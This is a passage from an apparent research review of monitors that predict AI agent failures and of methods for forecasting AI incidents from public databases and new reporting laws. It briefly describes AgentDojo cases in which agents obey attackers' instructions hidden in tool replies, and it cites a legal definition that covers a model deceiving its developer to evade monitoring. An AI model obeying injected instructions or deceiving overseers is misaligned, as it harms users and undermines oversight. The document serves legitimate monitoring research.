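| The request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| The agent will obey an attacker's hidden instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| A web agent's run will fail | 0.874 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold |

AUROC compares every harmful case with every harmless one, but recall under a tight false-alarm budget depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. Suppose 6% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94% score lower. The AUROC is 0.94, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% the monitor catches no harmful cases. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false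 alarms.

The zero recall in the third row comes from AgentDojo, a test in which a tool's reply contains an attacker's instructions and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times. The AUROC of 0.922 compares individual attempts, but recall is the share of 38 cases in which the monitor flagged at least one harmful attempt, which may explain part of the gap between them. This monitor also raised no false alarms in 75 cases, so its thresholds may have been stricter than necessary. Two other monitors used a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 10% of cases, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The test cases probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

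In the web-agent test, Gao had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set a threshold. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, the probability that none of them is in the top-scoring 5% of all harmless cases is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 59. For a 10% false-alarm budget, the minimum is 29. An agent that rarely succeeds may take a long time to produce enough successful runs.

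A fixed model computes its activations from its input, so they give no further information about the outcome to a monitor that already receives everything the model has read. They can still make the relevant information easier to extract, which reduces learning error. At the 5% budget, adding activations to a monitor that used the visible text raised recall from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. Adding them brought no measurable gain on AgentDojo, but that test covered only one layer of one fairly small model under one type of attack, so it doesn't show that activation monitors fail in general.

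### Monitors limited to visible behaviour

Many companies use a model through another company's service and have no access to its activations. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tested what a monitor can do with visible behaviour alone, using 2,183 runs by agents based on five different models. Some of the monitor's inputs summarise the run so far, such as how often the agent repeats an action, loops or causes an error. Others come from asking the agent several times at each step what it intends, what it will do and what it expects to change on the page. Disagreement among the answers may be a sign of trouble, but the extra questions take time and money.

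The labels differ from PrefixGuard's. A language model searched each failed run for the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and only the prefixes from that step on counted as failing. On 150 runs, these labels were within one step of human judgments 80% of the time. With these labels, an early alert no longer counts as a mistake just because the run has many steps left. But the monitor is partly detecting an error that has already happened, and forecasting only its consequences.

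The combined visible inputs gave an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and 0.74 to 0.85 on tasks on live websites. This was often as good as a method that used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, but for GPT-5.2 on WebArena-Lite, the visible inputs reached 0.65 and the probabilities 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not expose these probabilities, so that method could not be used. Its visible behaviour gave an AUROC of 0.75 on WebArena-Lite and 0.78 on the live websites, while asking it how confident it was gave 0.65 and 0.69.

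### Before, during and after a run

Some dangers are visible before an agent starts. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what monitors and auditors can find in an agent's configuration, in a partial run and in a finished run.

Before the run, we can only check whether the agent has tools or permissions that its task does not require. For example, a refund agent that can also delete bookings poses a risk whatever the customer asks. On 1,187 configurations, flagging every permission gave an F1 score of 0.60, where F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best language-model judge reached 0.70. This modest gain needs to be interpreted carefully, because the labels can contain shortcuts. In one of the six data sources, the necessary tool always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest got a perfect score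 without using any information about what the tools did.

The accuracy of predictions made during a run depended heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks, a monitor that used the run's size and the links between steps reached an AUROC of 0.74 a quarter of the way through, compared with 0.63 for a simple linear model of size and event counts. A more flexible model that used size alone reached 0.79, because failed runs in this dataset tend to be shorter. A live monitor could not use size in the same way, because the point at which a run is a quarter finished is only known once the run ends. In the test that point was already known, so the size of the first quarter indicated the length of the whole run.

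On τ-bench, no method reached an AUROC of 0.70 at any point in a run, even once the run had finished. This result doesn't show whether the records contained too little information to predict failure or the methods were weak. The methods relied mainly on the size and structure of a run, so one that made more use of the text might do better. Incorrect labels could also have lowered the scores, because researchers have found errors in the benchmark's airline tasks.

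After a run fails, an auditor can look for the step that caused the failure. In 126 failed runs from another dataset, GPT-5.5 identified that step on its first guess 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. Zhao and colleagues separately tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which were right in 45% to 50% of the same runs.

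## Telling a hard task from a failing run

A monitor can give failed runs higher risk scores than successful ones without detecting anything that goes wrong during a run. An agent fails some tasks almost every time, and a monitor that recognises those tasks will do well on any benchmark that mixes them with easy ones. Recognising hard tasks helps an operator decide which tasks to give the agent, but restarting a run makes sense only if the current attempt is more likely to fail than a new attempt at the same task.

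*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability to recognize a hard task separately from the ability to recognize a failing run. It used records of the same agent attempting the same task several times, so that only the run differed.

### A predictor that never sees the run

Their example uses two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy task nine times and the hard task once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. The runs include ten failures and ten successes, so AUROC compares 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

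| Pair | Number of pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Failure and success on the same task | 18 | 9 |

The AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor uses no information about individual runs. Within each task, the AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

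In general, the AUROC over all runs, called pooled AUROC, is a weighted average:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

The overall AUROC is w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross, where A_within is the AUROC for pairs from the same task, A_cross is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. For the Django tasks, this gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

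The weight w shrinks as a benchmark grows, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, half like the easy one and half like the hard one, w would be 0.07%. If a monitor learned to separate good and bad attempts at the same task perfectly, and its ranking across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004.

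### Repeated attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found equally small weights in real data. When a collection included several models, they counted two runs as a same-task pair only if both used the same model.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed outcomes | Same-task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (programming) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
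| SWE-rebench (programming) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Laguna-XS.2 runs (programming) | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 40.6% | 0.068% |

More than 99.93% of the pairs in each collection therefore compare different tasks or models. "Mixed outcomes" is the share of model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure. Only these combinations can contribute to within-task AUROC, so it doesn't cover tasks that a model always solved or always failed.

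An oracle that scored each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Within a task, its AUROC is 0.50 by design, which is chance level. A new task has no such history, and a predictor limited to the task description and the name of the software project reached only 0.60 on SWE-agent and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, however, the benchmark's own labels for difficulty and subject gave 0.83, and predictors that used the run reached 0.73 to 0.75.

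On SWE-agent, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour and text got better at distinguishing attempts as they went on:

| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Part of this rise could come from short runs dropping out, since fewer than half of the runs lasted long enough to be included in the last row. But among runs that reached ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

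On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67. The strength of the agent may explain some of the difference. At ten turns on SWE-agent, within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest of three Llama models and 0.569 for the largest. Stronger models also tended to have less predictable failures across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, but that collection averages fewer than 60 same-task pairs per model, so the individual scores are unreliable. A weak agent may fail by looping or repeating an error, which a monitor can detect, while a strong agent's failed attempt may look like competent work until the final test.

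Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar pattern with seven newer models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A difficulty score based on other models' results had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the run. Adding the run-based predictions to the difficulty score and the model's identity did not measurably improve performance. But each model attempted each issue only once, so these data can't distinguish an unlucky run from a model that is bad at that issue.

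### Published monitors and activations

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested other teams' methods, in case their own predictors were poor. They rebuilt Automata, a monitor that turns runs into sequences of states, and matched its published performance on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 compared with 0.799). After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

They also found that Automata's original test, like CatchBench's, scored each run a quarter of the way through, which revealed the run's final length. The AUROC was 0.63 on that test but fell to 0.57 when the monitor scored runs at a fixed point after a similar number of turns.

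EarlyEval, a released system for predicting outcomes early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.50 at that point and stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps.

Activations did little better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two open models after one, three, five and ten turns, and the average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Probes could identify the software project almost perfectly, so the activations did contain plenty of other information. For Laguna-XS.2, the test could rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a smaller effect. The probes were linear and used only the last token of each turn, so they could have missed a more complex pattern.

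### What a score near chance means

A within-task AUROC near 0.50 early in a run has three possible explanations. The cause of the failure may already exist but have left no evidence in the record, for example when a customer has been assigned the new version of the fare tool but the agent hasn't called it yet. The outcome may not be determined yet, because the agent's later steps are partly random. Or the record may contain evidence that the predictors are too weak to find.

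Comparing separate attempts can't distinguish a hidden cause of failure from later randomness, because in both cases the early part of a failing run looks like the early part of a successful one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from the same intermediate point, with everything outside the agent unchanged. If a hidden cause were already in place at that point, most of the copies would end the same way.

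The design of *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about weak predictors. The study trained a small language model directly on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, so recognising hard tasks didn't help it. After 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), its within-task AUROC was still 0.50, which is chance. A simpler predictor was also at about chance then, and rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. At 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs had run a test but only 33% had edited any code, so in most of them the agent had probably not yet made the change that would decide the outcome. These runs come from the same SWE-rebench collection, so they aren't independent confirmation, but scores were also near chance for three other combinations of model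 and agent software.

The predictors also seem weak, judging by their scores at the end of a run. By then, no later steps remain to add randomness, and the agent's edits determine whether the code passes the tests. Yet even then, EarlyEval's within-task AUROC on SWE-rebench stayed below 0.58. The hidden tests may check for things that the task description doesn't mention, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole shortfall. A predictor that misses so much at the end may also miss evidence earlier, so the early scores don't establish a limit on how well any predictor could do with the same information.

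### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested which kind of information is more useful to an operator with a limited budget. They replayed recorded runs until they had used a fixed number of tokens, and counted how many different tasks the agent had solved. One policy took the tasks in turn. Another started with the tasks that a different model had solved most often relative to the tokens they required. A third, more flexible policy began with the same success rates but updated them after each attempt.

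With two million tokens and 500 tasks, taking tasks in turn solved 53, the fixed ranking solved 167 and the flexible policy solved 162. A policy given every task's true success rate solved 173.

For the comparison with early stopping, they used Automata after five turns on the Laguna-XS.2 runs. They chose the thresholds on half of the same 500 tasks and tested the policies on the other 250. A policy that stopped unpromising runs but did not choose among tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the flexible policy, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the flexible policy reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, differences small enough to be due to chance.

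They also simulated monitors to find out how accurate one would have to be to help. Stopping runs after five turns began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of two to ten million tokens, probably because an operator with a tight budget attempts only the most promising tasks, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

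The advantage of choosing tasks may be smaller in practice. The replay used each task's average cost, calculated from runs that the operator wouldn't have made yet, and the fixed ranking required results from another model on the same tasks. An operator would have to estimate the difficulty of new tasks in advance. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that such estimates can be poor even when the AUROC for predicting outcomes is high.

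The required AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 also applies only when the tokens used are the only loss from a failed run. The airline can't skip customers with difficult refunds, and a wrong refund costs it money. Of the long-context runs in the original example, 14% end in a wrong refund. If interrupting a run prevents the mistake, flagging them all is worthwhile as long as a wrong refund costs more than about six times as much as a needless interruption (0.86/0.14). This holds even though the monitor's AUROC is only 0.58, and regardless of whether the risk comes from the request or the particular run.

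### Why restarting needs more than a difficulty score

If a monitor detects only how hard a task is, restarting the runs it flags does not increase the number of successes on average. In the Django example, it would flag all ten runs of the hard task. Each new attempt has a 10% chance of success, so restarting would rescue an average of 0.9 of the nine failures. It would also lose the one success 90% of the time, an average loss of 0.9 that cancels the gain, and the operator would have run ten extra attempts.

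Restarting could help if monitors could detect runs that are failing by chance. In repeated attempts by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. A second attempt therefore often has a real chance of succeeding, but operators can't tell from current predictors when it does.

A limited budget makes restarting worse, because the first attempt has already used part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed 224 combinations of agent, budget and restart rule, in which each restart came after 20,000 tokens and discarded all earlier work. In 223 of them, letting the run continue solved at least as many tasks with no more tokens, and in 216 it solved more tasks, used fewer tokens, or both. In one setting with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the lower-scoring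 half of the runs solved 20.7%.

That restart rule did beat restarting the same number of runs at random, by 2.0 percentage points. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute 1.7 of those points to the choice of which tasks to restart, and the rest to the choice between attempts at the same task. The rule did less damage than random restarts mainly because it restarted fewer runs on easy tasks.

### When intervention lowers success

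Interventions can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that could intervene up to three times in a run. It either undid the agent's last action or added a warning that the agent was likely to fail.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without the monitor, r the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with it. The change in the success rate is

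p × r − (1 − p) × d

The monitor therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. About 89% would have, and in the full test on 202 tasks, the better form of warning produced a gain of 2.8 points.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, no version of the monitor did better than leaving the agent alone. With the least harmful version, one model's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5%. Another model's success rate fell from 57% to 51% with the monitor, and to 49% with interventions made at the same rate but at random steps, so the monitor's choice of when to intervene made little difference. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct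 answer.

Much of the AUROC of 0.94 may come from differences in task difficulty, because the test samples came from only 21 tasks and were pooled to calculate the score. But better prediction would not have been enough. Even when Vasudev and colleagues intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed, success on HotPotQA rose by just 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

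### Studies that report savings

Other studies have found that stopping early does save money. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailFast, a small monitor for programming agents. With a target of stopping at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. A 20.4% saving would cut the cost per solved task by about 16%, even if the monitor stopped the full 5% and those tasks were never solved.

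Two differences from the early monitors could improve FailFast's predictions. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, and its training includes pairs of attempts at the same task and measures of how many tests the code passes along the way. But savings alone don't show that a monitor can detect bad runs. In the Django example, refusing the hard task would save half the tokens, if all runs used the same number, and lose one success in ten. A rule based only on the number of steps also saved 11.4% for the model on which FailFast saved 20.4%.

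Restarting seems to help much more when the agent is offered the code edits from its earlier attempt. With a looser limit on false alarms, restarting from nothing raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. Offering the edits raised it to 71.8% with the same alarms, but used 44% more tokens than a single attempt.

The monitor in *StopLoss* (2026), by Liang, Ma and colleagues, reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified. It kept 99% of the successes but caught only 5% of the failures. On harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it reduced the cost by 24%, but the number of tasks solved fell from 144 to 104. Each agent attempted each task only once, so there is no way to tell whether the monitor recognised failing runs or hard tasks.

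In *BAGEN* (2026), agents stopped when they judged that they could not finish within their budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports savings of 20% and 16% of steps on two benchmarks, but its method also stops runs that are predicted to succeed. This is useful for estimating an agent's success rate in fewer steps, but a customer needs those runs to finish.

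Liang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 5 to judge runs by another Claude model. It separated failures from successes better than any other monitor they tested, but it raised the cost per solved task by 35%, because reading the runs cost more than stopping them saved.

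## Forecasting how many AI incidents will occur

Regulators, and companies planning safeguards, need to know how many incidents to expect across all AI systems in use. Nobody has logs from so many systems, so forecasters use public databases built mainly from news reports. They therefore forecast the number of recorded incidents, which can rise even as AI systems become safer.

### Two public databases

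Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database (AIID). By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Most submissions are news articles. Human editors group articles about the same event into one incident, and the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Its definition of an incident covers both alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment.

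The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is mostly automated. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident must involve actual harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

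The monitor's total is larger partly because of how it counts. It may count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, and it can also include general stories about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

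Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. For the same question, AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries represented two cases of harm and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the 2025 entries summarised problems affecting many users.

Even careful readers disagree about what to count. Three people judged whether AIID entries described injury or damage involving autonomous vehicles. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

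### One forecast, step by step

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used AIID to forecast incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. Such forecasts matter for the total, because MIT's incident tracker attributes about half of recent reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. The forecast has four steps:

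1. Count the incidents in each month. There were 296 from March 2017 to September 2025, and months without any count as zero.
2. Correct the latest months for late reports. If AIID usually has 60% of a month's incidents by now and has recorded six, the estimate is 6/0.6 = 10. About 98% of recent deepfake incidents reached the database within four months, so Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last four months. They multiplied no count by more than five.
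3. Fit a model to the corrected counts and extend it by 12 months.
4. Calculate an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time if the model is right.

Abraham and colleagues fitted three models to the same counts:

| Model | How it extends the counts | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Fits a smooth curve that drifts back towards an average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
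| ARIMA | Uses recent values and recent forecast errors | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | Extends the recent trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The lowest and highest intervals don't overlap. Each interval is calculated as if its model were right, so none includes the uncertainty about which model to use. The average of the three forecasts, 9.3 incidents a month, doesn't show this disagreement. AIID recorded an average of 13.2 incidents a month from February to September 2025, so two of the models predict a fall and the third predicts a rise.

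The ARIMA interval also looks too narrow for monthly counts. If incidents happened independently at a steady average of 8.8 a month, about one month in six would have fewer than 5 or more than 12 by chance alone. Real counts probably vary more than that, because one famous case can prompt many reports.

### A sixfold to elevenfold rise by 2030

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon in November 2025 used the AI Incident Database (AIID) to project that yearly recorded incidents could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, which implies growth of about 43% to 62% a year. The upper end is roughly 2,500 incidents in 2030 alone, more than the whole database held in mid-2026.

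The team used yearly totals from the 1990s to 2025. Because the 2025 data was incomplete, they scaled it up according to how reports usually accumulate over a year and estimated a total of 215. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which the expected number grows by a constant percentage each year. They allowed the growth rate to change around 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise sharply, and gave recent years more weight. They ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to produce a 90% interval.

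To test the method, the team predicted the totals for 2022 to 2024 from earlier years. The method was much more accurate than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when incidents surged, but it was not more accurate every year. The team then used the errors from this test to adjust the width of their intervals, so the same three years can't also serve as an independent check. Three years of results would also be weak evidence of how accurate a forecast five years ahead will be.

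The team acknowledged other weaknesses. One person had compiled half of the reports, and that person's interests may have shaped the data. The model does not account for new laws and assumes that growth will continue indefinitely, although growth should slow once most people who want to use AI already do. AIID's human editors would also have to process several times as many incidents a year, or the recorded total would stop growing even if harm kept increasing.

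### A check against mandatory reports

Forecasts of recorded incidents are hard to check against real harm because hardly anyone counts all of it. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and report the miles driven each year.

Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test whether AIID can show how a type of incident is developing. Borrowing from epidemiology, they defined six phases, including "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". Each calls for a different policy response, from routine monitoring to urgent investigation. A rule assigned each month a phase based on how high the count was and whether it was rising.

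They applied the rule separately to AIID's incidents and to the DMV's collisions. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, and shifting them by up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

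In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But incidents involving autonomous vehicles in AIID rose slightly over the following months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge in media coverage.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIID, which also covers Tesla cars under human supervision and incidents outside California. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, while the DMV had collisions in every month, so the phases could not match in those 46. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is better than the overall kappa suggests but still poor. The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85, and does not explain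 the discrepancy.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from AIID than a formula can. By reading the reports, they identified when Cruise started and stopped operating in California, both of which changed how many self-driving cars were on the road. These dates are useful for estimating exposure, but they don't show whether each car became safer. The experts' reading also wasn't a blind test, since the same paper analyses the DMV data.

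### Three causes behind one number

A database count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × chance of being recorded

AIID and the OECD monitor record only the product. Suppose airlines use AI agents to handle 100 million refunds in one year, 20 refunds per million cause serious harm, and a database records 5% of those cases. The count is 100. The next year it is 200, and any of the last three columns could explain why:

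| | Year 1 | Year 2, much more use | Year 2, better reporting | Year 2, worse agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds handled | 100 million | 400 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| Harmful cases per million | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful cases | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Under two of the three explanations, the count doubles while harm per use halves. A regulator who saw only the counts might restrict agents that were becoming safer. The information ceiling applies here too. A better model wouldn't help, because the counts are identical in all three cases.

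The forecasts for year 3 can still differ widely. If greater use explains the rise, and use then stops growing while the error rate halves again, the count falls back to 100. If worse agents explain the rise and their error rate doubles again, the count reaches 400. Forecasting by extending past counts requires assuming that the three quantities will keep changing in a way that continues the trend.

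Forecasters can try to estimate the missing quantities with proxies. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the number of stars users had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, giving less weight to older stars. Relative to this measure, incidents from February to September 2025 were close to their historical average, even though the monthly count was the highest in the data. But people can star a tool without using it, and many deepfakes come from commercial services that have no stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal.

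They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure media attention. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. More incidents might also cause more searches, in which case adjusting for searches would remove some of the real increase in incidents.

### Stating a trend with incomplete data

Mengesha and colleagues offer a more modest alternative. Their framework compares two past periods to assess whether exposure and harm per use went up or down, but it doesn't forecast the number of incidents.

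The analyst begins with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm and exposure in both periods, from official data where possible and otherwise from proxies or expert judgment. The change in harm per use is the change in harm divided by the change in exposure. The two directions give one of four labels:

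| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either direction, the answer is "unclassifiable". The comparison doesn't require knowing what share of harm gets recorded, as long as that share stays the same, because it then cancels out.

The US road-safety regulator recorded 537 autonomous-vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.9. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that miles driven rose by a factor of 3.3, from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, so the trend is labelled "mitigating".

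The estimate for 2025 is rough. It starts from mileage milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo announced and divides by Waymo's share of all autonomous miles. For that share, Mengesha and colleagues used the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. If Waymo's share were 68%, the total for 2025 would be only about 137 million miles, but the crash rate would still fall, to 7.5 per million miles.

The analyst expresses such doubts by assigning each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 1.5 means that the true value probably lies between two-thirds and one and a half times the estimate. With factors of 1.5 for miles and 1.1 for crashes, the crash rate in 2025 was between about 0.32 and 1.04 times the rate in 2024, and "mitigating" gets a weight of 91%. The factors are rough judgments, so the 91% is less precise than it looks.

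The evidence is weaker for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share fell from 60% to 33%. The label is again "mitigating", with a weight of 59%, although the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

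That fall in the share depends on figures from one company, OpenAI, which published how often several of its models gave undesired answers in a set of challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied these rates to all such conversations with any company's chatbot. This probably overstates the harm, because typical conversations are likely easier to handle. It may also misstate the trend if other companies' chatbots improved more slowly.

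Deliberate attacks are even harder to forecast because attackers don't report their failed attempts. In one large collection of security incidents, data breaches at big financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Many of the sector's records don't state the size of the firm, and nobody knows how many attacks there were. Mengesha and colleagues therefore leave the trend in AI-enabled attacks on these firms unclassified.

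### What the law will add

New laws oblige some companies to report AI incidents, which could replace part of this guesswork. They cover different systems and start at different times:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
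| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, as in California | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or deploy systems for uses such as hiring | Serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products. Once the duty to report incidents takes effect, companies will have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

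The EU reports should help most with causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's forms cover the likely cause in the initial report and the root cause in the final one. The forms also identify the product and its software version, so investigators could link incidents to a particular update. California's definition of an incident includes some events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU definition excludes near misses because it requires actual harm.

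The lack of exposure data remains the larger gap. Neither Sidhu and colleagues nor Mengesha and colleagues describe any duty in these laws to state how often people use a system when reporting an incident. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform after release, which could include usage, but it prescribes no method of analysis. California's rules for self-driving cars are one model for such a duty, because they require the same companies to report both collisions and miles driven.

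Outside forecasters may see little of the new data. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure. Those two laws also focus on catastrophes, most of which are of types that have never happened. Past counts offer little basis for forecasting these, so estimating their likelihood requires other methods.

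*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises the New York law for choosing which models to cover by the computing power and money used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this misses the risks of agents, which depend more on how independently a system works, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe incidents. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole supply chain. They also want cheaper ways to report, because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

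Wider reporting duties would also distort the trend that forecasters are trying to measure. If a new law raised the share of harmful cases recorded from 5% to 25%, the number of recorded incidents would rise fivefold with no change in harm. Forecasters would have to estimate that jump separately or start a new series on the date the law took effect.

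## Measuring how much a predictor misses for want of information

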